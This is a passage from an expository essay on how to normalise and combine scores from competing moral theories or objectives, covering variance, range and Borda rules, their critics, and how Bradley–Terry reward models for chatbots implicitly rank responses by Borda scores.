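The paper states that the distance equals the standard deviation, which leaves out the factor √*n*. The omission makes no difference when every objective scores the same options, but it matters when the agent averages over decisions of different sizes. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face a choice between two options or between eight. One objective's scores have a standard deviation of 3 among the two options and 1 among the eight, and a second objective has these figures reversed. The average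 standard deviation is 2 for both, but the average distance is about 3.5 for the first objective and 4.9 for the second. Equalising distances would leave the second with only about 70 per cent of the influence it has when the agent equalises standard deviations. Dividing the sum of squares by *n* before taking the root removes the discrepancy, but doing so adds an assumption about how much large decisions should count.

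A bigger assumption is that distance means straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. Other ways of measuring it lead to other rules.

| Distance from a set of equal scores | Nearest set of equal scores | Smallest distance | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squared gaps | All at the mean | √*n* × standard deviation | Variance |
| Sum of absolute gaps | All at the median | *n* × MADAM | MADAM |
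| Largest absolute gap | All halfway between best and worst | Half the range | Range |

The argument therefore supports range normalisation too, even though the same authors reject that rule because of cases like Sophie's. They acknowledge that Euclidean distance is not obviously correct and that infinitely many other distances lie between the ones in the table. Unlike the others, Euclidean distance treats all directions in the space alike.

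This symmetry has no clear connection to influence. In a large set of options, one objective might score a single option at 1 and the rest at 0, while a second scores two options at 0.71 and the rest at 0. By Euclidean distance, the two have almost exactly the same influence. By the sum of absolute gaps, the second has about 1.4 times as much influence as the first, and by the largest gap, about 0.7 times as much. Each distance trades off influence over more options against stronger influence over fewer at a different rate, and the idea of distance from indifference does not determine which rate is right.

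In *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015), Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues prove a theorem that may seem to support scaling by variance. They look for a natural distance between two people's preferences and impose two conditions. First, relabelling the options must not change any distance. Second, if Alice's preferences move to Betty's by the shortest path, Alice must keep every view she and Betty shared at the start. With four or more options, only one smooth kind of distance meets both conditions, apart from the choice of unit. It is the distance along the surface of a sphere on which every set of utilities has a mean of zero and the same sum of squares.

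Variance normalisation produces this picture, but the theorem does not justify the rule. Durand and colleagues consider only Riemannian distances, which are Euclidean at very small scales, so they exclude the other two distances in the table. Their space also excludes complete indifference, which is the reference point for every measurement in the argument about equal say. They warn that the theorem has no bearing on comparisons of utility between people.

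### The effect of a little more credence

The other argument starts from voting power, the probability that one person's vote decides an election if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Moral theories have varying amounts of an agent's credence instead of one vote each, so Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors ask what happens when an agent who knows nothing about how its credence will be divided moves a tiny amount of it to one theory.

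Let *S* stand for the total scores before the change and *T* for the theory's own normalised scores. Moving a share *p* of the credence to the theory changes the totals to (1 − *p*)*S* + *pT*. One can then calculate the probability that a different option scores highest, and the expected gain, which is how much better the new choice is on average, measured by *T*. Dividing each by *p* and letting *p* shrink to zero gives a rate of influence per unit of credence, which the authors average over the decisions the agent might face.

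The result needs five assumptions. The authors describe the last three as assumptions of ignorance.

- **Smoothness.** The probability distribution of *S* has no jumps. If the existing totals were certain to be tied, even the smallest addition of credence would decide the matter and the rate would be infinite.
- **Boundedness.** The probability of changing a decision, divided by *p*, stays below a limit whose average over decisions is finite.
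- **Symmetry.** Swapping the labels of the options does not change the probabilities of their total scores.
- **Full spread.** Almost every combination of total scores has a positive probability density, so near-ties can occur.
- **Independent menus.** Whether one option is available in a decision does not depend on which others are.

The main step of the proof compares two options, A and B. Suppose the theory scores A higher than B by an amount *d*, but B is ahead in the existing totals. The extra credence puts A ahead only if B's lead is smaller than *pd*/(1 − *p*), which is about *pd* when *p* is small. Because the distribution is smooth, the probability that the lead falls within this narrow band is proportional to the band's width. The chance that a little more credence reverses the order of A and B is therefore proportional to *d*.

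If the order changes, the theory's score for the chosen option rises by *d*. The expected gain is *d* times the probability of the change, so it is proportional to *d*². Near-ties among three or more options are so rare that their effect vanishes as *p* shrinks. By symmetry, every pair of options in a decision is equally likely to be nearly tied at the top, so the calculation reduces to an average over pairs. The probability of changing the decision depends on the average size of *d*, which is MD. The expected gain depends on the average of *d*², which is always twice the variance.

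The theorem is that, under the five assumptions, all theories have an equal chance of changing the decision if and only if the agent normalises by MD, and an equal expected gain if and only if it normalises by variance. In the four-option example above, the average squared difference is 108 for both objectives, while the average difference is 8 for objective 1 and 7.5 for objective 2. A little more credence in objective 1 would therefore change the decision slightly more often than the same increase for objective 2, but the expected gain would be equal.

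Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer expected gain as the measure of influence. On a utilitarian view, deciding whether someone gets pricked with a pin matters far less than deciding whether a million people die, but a measure that only counts changed decisions treats the two alike. Ordinary studies of voting power leave out the strength of preferences because that information is usually unavailable, but here the theories provide it.

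### What the voting-power theorem assumes

Unlike the distance argument, this one gives a reason for squaring the differences. A larger difference makes the theory more likely to change the decision and also makes the change more valuable. MacAskill and colleagues find this argument the more compelling of the two, but its conclusion depends heavily on what the agent is assumed not to know.

Symmetry requires that, before the theory receives its extra credence, the total scores of an ordinary afternoon and the end of civilisation are as likely to be close as those of two ordinary afternoons. Real moral theories mostly agree about catastrophes, so the totals for catastrophic and ordinary options are rarely close, and a little more credence in utilitarianism almost never decides between them. But the differences in value that utilitarianism assigns between these options still add to its variance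 and shrink its scores everywhere else. It therefore has less than an equal say in the decisions on which the theories disagree.

Independent menus are also unrealistic. "Lie to the murderer" is an option only when "tell the murderer the truth" is one too, and nobody has to choose between pricking a finger and starting a nuclear war. If options are assumed to be available independently, the difference between the finger and the war counts towards the average according to how often each option occurs, even though the two never occur together. An agent that knew which options tend to appear together would average only over pairs it might have to choose between.

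Another difficulty is that the expected gain has no fixed unit, because a theory's scores have none. The solution is to require self-consistency, meaning that the agent must measure gains on the same normalised scale that it uses to choose. Multiplying a theory's scores by *k* then multiplies both its chance of changing the decision and the size of its gain by *k*, so the expected gain is multiplied by *k*². Only one value of *k* brings the expected gain to a given level, which is why the theorem singles out one rule.

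The demand defines the scale by a condition on the scale itself, but this circularity is harmless because the condition has exactly one solution. It does mean that "equal gain" is undefined until the agent adopts the rule. Someone could instead measure gains as a share of each objective's range while still choosing by the normalised scores. Equalising those gains would make the agent divide each objective by the ratio of its variance to its range. For two objectives with the same range, this amounts to dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation. In the hundred-option example, it would shrink the two-level objective to a fiftieth, instead of a seventh, relative to the one with rare extremes at both ends. Using one scale for both measuring gains and choosing is simpler, but simplicity is a different reason from fairness. The MD result does not have this problem, because a probability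 needs no unit.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors tentatively conclude that variance is the best statistical measure, because it is the only one that both arguments support and it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each. The two arguments agree for a single set of options but can disagree over several sets, even without the factor √*n*, because one averages standard deviations and the other averages squared differences. For example, across two equally likely decisions, an objective with standard deviations of 2 and 2 has the same average standard deviation as an objective with 1 and 3, but the first has an average variance of 4 and the second has 5.

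Ecoffet and Lehman derive a form of variance voting in a different way. They model the theories as players in a game who vote on the scales of their scores instead of directly on the options, and show that the outcome equalises variance under certain assumptions.

### Duplicates and unbounded objectives

MacAskill and colleagues discuss the objection that variance depends on how one counts the options. In their four-option example, both objectives have a variance of 54. Suppose option D turns out to be two options, D′ and D″, with no morally relevant difference between them, like flicking a switch left or right. The variance then rises to 59.2 for objective 1 and 66.2 for objective 2, so objective 2 loses influence.

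Splitting D into two options can change the decision. An agent with 39 per cent credence in objective 1 and 61 per cent in objective 2 chooses D before the split and A after it, because adding a second way of doing D weakens the objective that favours D. Range normalisation does not have this problem.

They answer by giving every option a size, using a probability measure that assigns 1 to the whole set. If D has size 1/4, the sizes of D′ and D″ add up to 1/4, and the weighted variance remains 54 for both objectives. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that this handles splitting an option but not adding a duplicate. When a new option exactly as good as an old one on every theory becomes available, the old option does not shrink. The two together have more weight than the old one had alone, so the variance over the available options changes again. Computing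 the scale over a fixed set of possible options avoids this, but requires specifying that set.

A measure also lets variance normalisation handle many objectives that have no best or worst option. Suppose the possible scores are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each is a fifth as likely as the one before. The range is infinite, but the variance is about 8.9. If each score is instead a third as likely as the one before, the mean is still finite but the variance is infinite. MADAM and MD remain finite in this case, an advantage that neither argument for variance addresses.

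### A plan that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson's main criticism concerns plans made before the agent learns something. In the example, an agent has equal credence in two theories and expects a new argument that will favour one of them. If the argument favours theory 1, the agent will choose between "up", which scores 5 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and "down", which scores 4 on both. If it favours theory 2, "up" will instead score 1 on theory 1 and 5 on theory 2, and "down" will still score 4 on both.

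Suppose the news will raise the favoured theory's credence to 60 per cent. With only two options available, variance normalisation treats the gap between them as equally large on both theories, so the agent sides with the favoured theory and chooses "up" either way. If theory 1 is true, the news has a 60 per cent probability of favouring it, so the plan's expected value on theory 1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, whereas always choosing "down" would give 4. The same holds for theory 2. The agent's plan is therefore worse in expectation on both theories, and showing this requires no comparison between them.

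The stakes in this example depend on which theory the news supports, which one might object to. Gustafsson gets the same result in a longer version where a separate random event sets the stakes. Credence again shifts to 60 per cent, and the plan that variance normalisation requires has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, while an available alternative has 6 on each.

The criticism also applies to range normalisation and the Borda rule if the agent rescales for each decision separately. An agent that sets its scale only once, over a wider set of options, can choose "down" in both cases. Gustafsson doubts there is a good way to pick the wider set. Without weights, the variance over all possible options is undefined for some unbounded theories. Weights that follow the agent's current beliefs about which options are available bring back the original problem. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors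 use the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it started from before any evidence, so that the exchange rate doesn't change as the agent learns. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on the priors they once had, and he cites Pivato's complaint that nothing justifies the measure except that the theory requires one.

Gustafsson adds that an agent with any constant exchange rate between theories, even an arbitrary one, never follows a plan that is worse on every theory. Avoiding such plans is therefore a reason to keep the exchange rate fixed, but not a reason to prefer variance when setting it.

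## Scoring by rank: the Borda rule

Range and variance normalisation require a measure of how much better one option is than another, but some objectives only rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which difference in wrongness is larger.

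The Borda rule, named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda, combines such objectives by counting. For each objective, an option gets one point for every option it beats. The agent multiplies the points by the objective's weight, adds them up and picks the option with the highest total:

*B(a) = Σ wᵢ × (number of options that objective i ranks below a)*

If an objective ranks some options as equal, MacAskill and colleagues also subtract the number of options ranked above *a*. Every objective's points then sum to zero, so an objective doesn't lose influence because of its ties. Without ties, the subtraction doesn't change the order of the options.

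### Against following the favourite

William MacAskill argued for the Borda rule in *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016), which became a chapter of his book with Bykvist and Ord. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that an agent that cannot compare theories must either follow the theory it finds most credible ("my favourite theory") or pick the option most likely to be best ("my favourite option").

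In the main example against both, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent. An acquittal will set off a deadly riot, but a retrial will lead to an acquittal later, when a riot is much less likely.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | retrial, acquit, convict |
| Deontology | 31% | acquit, retrial, convict |

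The judge should convict under both "favourite" rules, although conviction comes last on theories that hold 65 per cent of the credence. The Borda rule selects a retrial, which scores 1.34, against 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction. A retrial is at least second best on every theory, but the "favourite" rules count only first places.

A retrial also beats each alternative head to head, by 65 to 35 and by 69 to 31. Many voting theorists prefer Condorcet methods, which always elect such an option if there is one. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because of what can happen when an agent becomes more confident in a theory. In their example, a military commander has four options and five theories, and then hears a good argument for the last theory.

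| Ranking, best first | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

The Simpson–Kramer method, a simple Condorcet method, picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. It picks D before the argument and B afterwards. But the theory that gained credence ranks D above B, so believing that theory more has led the commander to an option it ranks lower. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method can produce this kind of result. The Borda rule instead moves the commander from A, which the last theory ranks lowest, to D, which it ranks second.

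Among the well-known voting methods, only scoring rules, which give fixed points for each place in a ranking, avoid this flaw. "My favourite option" is a scoring rule that gives one point for first place and none for the rest. Peyton Young showed in 1974 that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that also satisfies cancellation, which means that all the options tie if, for every pair of options, the weight favouring one equals the weight favouring the other.

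One objection to cancellation is that if an agent is evenly split between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, a cautious person might prefer B, which is never worst. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an agent who is neutral about risk when adding scores should also be neutral when adding ranks. This is reasonable for theories that only rank the options. With theories that contain more than a ranking, the agent can check whether B is close to the top or the bottom.

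### What ranks leave out

Objectives 1 and 2 in this table rank the options in the same order, but going from C to B is worth 99 points on objective 1 and one point on objective 2. Objective 3 ranks the options in the reverse order.

| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 99 | 1 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to objectives 1 and 3. With range normalisation, B scores 0.745 and the other two each score 0.5. If objective 2 replaces objective 1, B drops to 0.255 and becomes the worst choice. The Borda rule produces a three-way tie in both cases.

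For this reason, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule only for theories that give just a ranking, and variance normalisation for incomparable theories that also have strengths of preference. They tentatively suggest that an agent who believes in both kinds at once treat the Borda points of a ranking-only theory as ordinary scores, scale them to the same variance as the other theories' scores, and add all the scores in one step.

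Merging comparable theories before applying the Borda rule can help a theory when the agent loses credence in it. Suppose an agent has 4/9 credence in a theory that ranks A above B above C but gives no scores. It has 2/9 credence in a theory that scores them 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a comparable theory that scores them 0, 10 and 20. If the agent first merges the two scored theories, the result ranks C first and carries 5/9 of the weight, so C wins. If the agent then drops the 2/9 theory, which ranks A first, the remaining weights become 4/7 and 3/7, and A wins. If the agent instead applies the Borda rule to all the theories separately, A wins both before and after the change.

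### Adding, removing and splitting options

Suppose an agent gives one objective a weight of 0.6 and another a weight of 0.4. Option A ranks above B on the heavier objective and below B on the lighter one, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Then option C becomes available, and the rankings are A, B, C on the heavier objective and B, C, A on the lighter one.

| Option | Points from the heavier objective | Points from the lighter objective | Total |
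|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 2 | 0.4 × 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.6 × 1 | 0.4 × 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.6 × 0 | 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 |

B now wins, although C ranks below B on both objectives and the order of A and B is unchanged on each. On the lighter objective, C falls between B and A, which widens the gap between them from one point to two. On the heavier objective, C comes below both, so the gap stays at one. With at least 99 options like C, even an objective with 1 per cent of the weight can decide between A and B.

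Removing an option can also change the winner. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, a manager choosing between three applicants has 30 per cent credence in the ranking A, B, C, 30 per cent in B, C, A and 40 per cent in C, A, B. Applicant C wins with 1.1 points, against 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B. If A withdraws, B beats C by 0.6 points to 0.4.

As with variance, the result depends on what counts as one option. In an example by Graham Oddie, Sophie can do nothing about a runaway trolley, flick a switch so that it kills one person instead of five, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the switch first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30 per cent in each of two Kantian views that rank doing nothing first. One of them ranks the switch above pushing, and the other ranks the two equally. Each view scores an option by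 the number of options below it minus the number above it. Weighted by her credences, the switch scores 0.5, doing nothing 0.4 and pushing −0.9. If Sophie notices that she can flick the switch to the left or to the right, each way of flicking it scores 0.5 but doing nothing rises to 0.6, so the rule now favours letting the five people die.

MacAskill and colleagues again give each option a size. An option's score is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If the three original options each have size 1/3, and the two ways of flicking the switch share the 1/3 given to flicking it, then flicking the switch scores 0.17 and doing nothing scores 0.13, both before and after the split. Sizes also let the rule handle infinitely many options.

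Giving options sizes doesn't stop a new option from changing the decision, as Gustafsson pointed out about variance. In the example with weights 0.6 and 0.4, B overtakes A whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the total size, so the decision depends on C's share, which neither objective determines.

### Borda scores in reward models

The Borda rule also appears in machine learning, although developers did not set out to use it. Many chatbots learn from human feedback: people (called annotators) compare two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, to these choices, and then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of someone preferring response *a* to response *b* depends on the difference between their rewards:

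*P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))*

A reward model may be trained on comparisons that reflect different aims, either because the annotators' aims differ or because the developers pooled comparisons made for different purposes. The model gives each response only one score, so that score has to combine the aims. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the model ranks responses by their Borda scores, which measure how often each response would win against a randomly chosen alternative. Each aim's weight is its share of the comparisons.

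The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the model's average predicted win rate for each response equals that response's actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so the response that wins more often must have the higher reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equality back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

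The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score. (A small penalty on large rewards keeps the scores finite even if a response always wins.) Halpern and colleagues relax the second assumption by letting developers draw the responses from any distribution. The Borda score is then the win rate against alternatives from that distribution.

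Adding a third option can also reverse a reward model's ranking of the first two. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank A, B, C and 40 per cent rank B, C, A. A reward model fitted only to comparisons of A and B scores A about 0.4 higher than B. If the model is fitted to all three pairs equally, it scores B about 0.3 higher than A and predicts that 58 per cent of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do.

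Near-copies of a response, such as paraphrases, can shift the rewards in the same way. According to Halpern and colleagues, Procaccia and co-authors fixed this by weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response being compared. This resembles giving options sizes, but it also handles duplicates, because a new near-copy takes its weight from the original. The method still requires a choice of how to measure closeness.

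### Lost stakes

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate how scoring by rank ignores how much each user has at stake, using a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore gives low scores to responses about the grants. This spares most users a minor annoyance but deprives a few of information they need to afford college.

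The Borda rule can also give the highest reward to a response that has a lower average value than another and loses to it by a majority. Suppose 60 per cent of users value response *a* at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response *b* is valued at 3 by 90 per cent of users and at 1 by the remaining tenth, all of whom value *a* at 0. Everyone values response *c* at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and *a* beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But *b* beats *c* by 90 to 10, so *b* gets the highest reward, with a total of 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 against 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for *a*.

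These comparisons with average utility assume that the users' utilities already share a scale. If the objectives are incommensurable, there is no true average to compare the Borda score with. If a common scale exists, the Borda order matches the order by average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent, follow the same distribution for every response, and can be small.

In general, no method can recover a response's average value from one comparison per user. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one case, response B is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the rest. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. B's average is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, but users split evenly between A and B in both. Asking each person for more comparisons can help. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per annotator are enough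 to work out how preferences vary across the population.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option's average utility equalled its number, but above 0.8 the utility was either double the number or zero, with equal probability. The Borda score halves at 0.8, from 0.9 to 0.45, while the average utility keeps rising. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score.

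They also fitted reward models to comparisons of chatbot responses, some judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The model fitted to the helpfulness data gave the harmful response the higher score in 52.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 3.7 per cent for the harmlessness data and 25.1 per cent for both. Many ways of pooling the criteria would give a figure in between, so this result is weaker evidence for the Borda rule than the artificial test. Other models estimated a range of scores for each response, and using the low end of that range reduced the rate to 13.4 per cent in the best version.

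### Whether reward models should use the rule

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) objects to the Borda rule with an example about colours. Two people prefer red to green to blue, and three prefer blue to red to green. Red wins with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, although three of the five people rank blue first. MacAskill praised the same behaviour in the judge's case, where the winner was also an option that no ranking put last.

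The rule doesn't reliably find compromises, however. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) has an example in which the option with the highest total utility isn't the best on any query. It gets 3 points and loses to an option with 4.

Developers can change the voting rule by changing how they process the comparisons. If they replace each set of votes on a pair with the majority's choice before fitting, the reward model ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. This is called the Copeland rule, and under it blue beats red. But if more than half of the annotators share one ranking, the reward model reproduces that ranking whatever the other annotators prefer, as "my favourite theory" would. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) obtains other voting rules by changing the loss function, the measure of error that fitting minimises.

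Another alternative is to give up on a single score and use a maximal lottery, which randomises between options so that no other lottery beats it on average. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that always choosing the top Borda scorer then represents the group badly. Halpern and colleagues report how much average utility each method can lose in the worst case, assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The loss depends on *η*, which measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. For large *η*, the best achievable average can be at least about *η* times the Borda winner's. For the maximal lottery, the factor is at most about *η*/2, and no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee better.

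Real reward models may not follow the Borda rule, because they cannot give every response an independent score. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and co-authors about models that compute the reward as a weighted sum of a response's features. It shows that such a model can give response *b* a higher reward than response *a* even if every annotator prefers *a*. The Borda rule never does this, but a model with few adjustable weights may have to rank some pairs wrongly to fit the rest, including pairs on which all annotators agree.

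## Choosing the set of options to measure

Range, variance and rank are all measured over some set of options. This reference set, along with the probability or size of each option in it, can matter as much as the normalisation rule. When the set contains only two options, all three rules lead to the same choice, but measuring over a larger set could reverse that choice.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* takes two terms for this choice of options from Amartya Sen. Narrow normalisation computes a new scale for each decision from the options then available, while broad normalisation computes a single scale from all the decisions the agent might face. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong uses the set of all deterministic policies, because a policy is what the agent really controls. He scores each policy by its expected utility,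 so a catastrophe that no policy could make likely has little effect on the scale.

### Going in circles

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prove that any narrow statistical normalisation can lead an agent to make cyclic choices. Their example has three options and three theories.

| Option | Theory R (credence 0.4) | Theory S (credence 0.3) | Theory T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
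| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose only A and B are available. A narrow rule rescales the gap between their scores to the same size for every theory, so the rescaled scores differ only in which option each theory prefers. R and T prefer B, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If only B and C are available, R and S prefer C, which also wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If only C and A are available, S and T prefer A, which wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The agent therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

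The circle disappears if the agent sets its scale once over all three options. Each theory uses the scores 0, 1 and 2 once, so they all get the same scale, and the totals are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C. The agent then prefers C to B and B to A whichever pair it faces. (With the labels A and B swapped, this is the case of the manager and the three job applicants from the previous section.)

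Such circles might let someone exploit the agent with a "money pump". An agent that starts with A would swap it for B, then B for C, and then C for a slightly worse version of A. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that this argument works and cite Arif Ahmed, who argues that agents with cyclical preferences across decisions need not be vulnerable. They are less sure about contraction consistency, the requirement that removing options the agent would not have chosen leaves its choice unchanged. They think someone could reasonably reject narrow rules for violating it. Gustafsson's objection remains even if money pumps are harmless, because his example of a plan that is worse on every theory does not depend on a circle.

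### Decisions that matter more than others

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors give more weight to a second objection, that a narrow rule treats every decision as equally important to every theory. Suppose an agent faces unrelated decisions on Monday and Tuesday, each with two options. The two objectives favour different options both times, and the table shows the gap between the options' scores under each objective.

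| | Gap on objective 1 | Gap on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 10 |

Suppose objective 1 has 55 per cent of the weight. A narrow rule rescales all four gaps to 1, so the agent picks the better option for objective 1 on both days. It gets all 11 available points on objective 1 and none on objective 2, despite objective 2 having 45 per cent of the weight. A broad rule that covers both expected decisions divides each objective by its average gap, which is 5.5 for both. Before that division, the weighted gaps for objectives 1 and 2 are 5.5 and 0.45 on Monday, and 0.55 and 4.5 on Tuesday. The agent therefore picks the better option for objective 1 on Monday and for objective 2 on Tuesday, and gets 10 of the 11 available points on each.

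MacAskill and colleagues reply, as they did in defending equal say, that incomparable theories have no true stakes for a rule to misrepresent. But the table shows only that Monday matters ten times as much as Tuesday on objective 1 and a tenth as much on objective 2. Each objective's own interval scale contains that information, so the table needs no comparison between objectives. A narrow rule discards the information, and as a result the objective with slightly less weight loses everything.

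A narrow rule's answer also depends on what counts as one decision. If the agent plans both days together, it chooses among four combinations, and each objective's range over them is 11. Narrow range normalisation then picks the same compromise as the broad rule. An agent that chooses a complete policy at the start, as in Armstrong's setting, makes only one decision, so it gets this benefit automatically.

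### A prior over decisions

To make a broad rule precise, one has to say which decisions count and how much. Sepielli suggested measuring all conceivable options together. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors object that, on many moral views, the value of an option depends on what else the agent could have done, so an option may have no single score to enter. They use the average spread over decisions instead:

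*scale of u = Σ P(D) × (spread of u over the options in D)*

The sum runs over every decision *D* the agent might face, and the spread can be the range or another measure. *P(D)* is the probability of facing *D* according to the agent's fundamental prior, which stays fixed as the agent learns. If the agent used its current probabilities instead, it might have to choose A knowing that it would afterwards wish it had chosen B.

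Nobody can compute this sum, because doing so requires knowing, at least roughly, where each theory places an option among all the options one might ever have had. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors admit this, but reply that they are defining which choice is correct, not offering a procedure for finding it. Two of them, MacAskill and Ord, also co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, which tentatively favours narrow rules, mainly because they are easier to use and cope better with a problem about incomparability. According to the book, an agent using the broad Borda rule would have no idea what score to give any available option.

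The prior also differs from person to person. Suppose two people both give objective 1 only 20 per cent of the weight and both face Monday's decision. The first person's prior was that the two kinds of decision were equally likely, so both objectives have a scale of 5.5, and objective 1 outweighs objective 2 by 0.36 to 0.15. The second person's prior was that Monday's kind of decision had a probability of 90 per cent, so the scales are 9.1 for objective 1 and 1.9 for objective 2, and objective 2 outweighs objective 1 by 0.42 to 0.22. Although the two people agree about the theories and the decision, they should do opposite things because they once had different expectations about which decisions would come up.

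For a subjective Bayesian, a fundamental prior is a psychological fact about the agent, while an objective Bayesian thinks there are facts that constrain what it should be. Only a strict form of objective Bayesianism would make the two people agree. When the objectives are different people's preferences, the rule needs one prior for everybody. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors don't count this as an extra drawback, because John Broome showed that people who disagree about probabilities cannot, in general, be combined into a coherent group that respects unanimity.

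A broad reference set can also include outcomes that will never happen. A commenter on Armstrong's essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* objects that this makes it possible to manipulate the scale. Adding impossible outcomes that one theory rates as wonderful or terrible, and another as nearly neutral, reduces the first theory's influence on every real choice. The same commenter counters that, before the agent knows which outcomes are impossible, an efficient way of combining theories must not depend on what turns out to be achievable. This reply is strong for outcomes that were once plausible, but it does not help with outcomes that nobody ever had reason to expect. A fundamental prior gives those outcomes little weight only if the prior was sensible to begin with.

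### Eight ways to do the same thing

After settling which decisions count, the agent still has to decide what to treat as one option. Suppose objective 1 scores three options 1, 0 and 0, and objective 2 scores them 0, 1 and 0. The two sets of scores have the same spread on every measure, so the agent picks the option that scores highest on the objective with more weight.

Now suppose the first option is to post a letter, and the agent notices eight identical letterboxes. If it counts each one as a separate option, it has ten. Eight of them score 1 on objective 1, and just one of the ten scores 1 on objective 2. The standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.3, so after variance normalisation a unit of objective 2 is worth 4/3 of a unit of objective 1.

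| Rule | Spread of objective 1 | Spread of objective 2 | Weight that objective 1 needs to prevail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Variance (standard deviation) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 57% |
| MD | 0.32 | 0.18 | 64% |
| MADAM | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67% |
| Mean to minimum | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |
| Maximum to mean | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |

Only range normalisation is unaffected, because copying an option cannot change the best or worst score. Under variance normalisation, a unit of objective 2 in this example never becomes worth more than about 1.41 units of objective 1, however many letterboxes there are. The mean-to-minimum and maximum-to-mean scales have no such limit. Copying the option that scores highest on an objective weakens that objective on the mean-to-minimum scale and strengthens it on the maximum-to-mean scale.

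### The colour of the ink

Armstrong regards a different kind of duplication as a bigger problem for variance. Suppose an agent will find itself in one of two worlds, X or Y, each with probability 0.5, and will learn which before it acts. It has two options in each world. Objective 1 depends only on what happens in X, where one option scores 1 and the other 0. A policy's expected score on objective 1 is therefore 0.5 or 0, and the variance over all policies is 1/16.

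Suppose that in world X the agent will read a proposal written in either red or blue ink, with equal probability. The colour doesn't matter to any objective, but the agent has more policies because it can act differently for each colour. On objective 1, a quarter of the policies score 0.5, a quarter score 0, and half score 0.25 because they do the right thing for only one colour. The variance falls to 1/32. Because the agent divides by the standard deviation, objective 1's normalised scores grow by a factor of the square root of two, or about 41 per cent.

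If a world has probability *p* and an objective's scores within it have variance *V*, the world contributes *p²V* to the variance over policies. If the world is split into two equal halves with separate choices, each half contributes (*p*/2)²*V*, for a total of *p²V*/2. Each half also contributes *p*/2 times the maximum score to the overall maximum, so together they contribute *p* times the maximum, as before. The same is true of the minimum and the mean, so the range, maximum-to-mean and mean-to-minimum scales stay the same.

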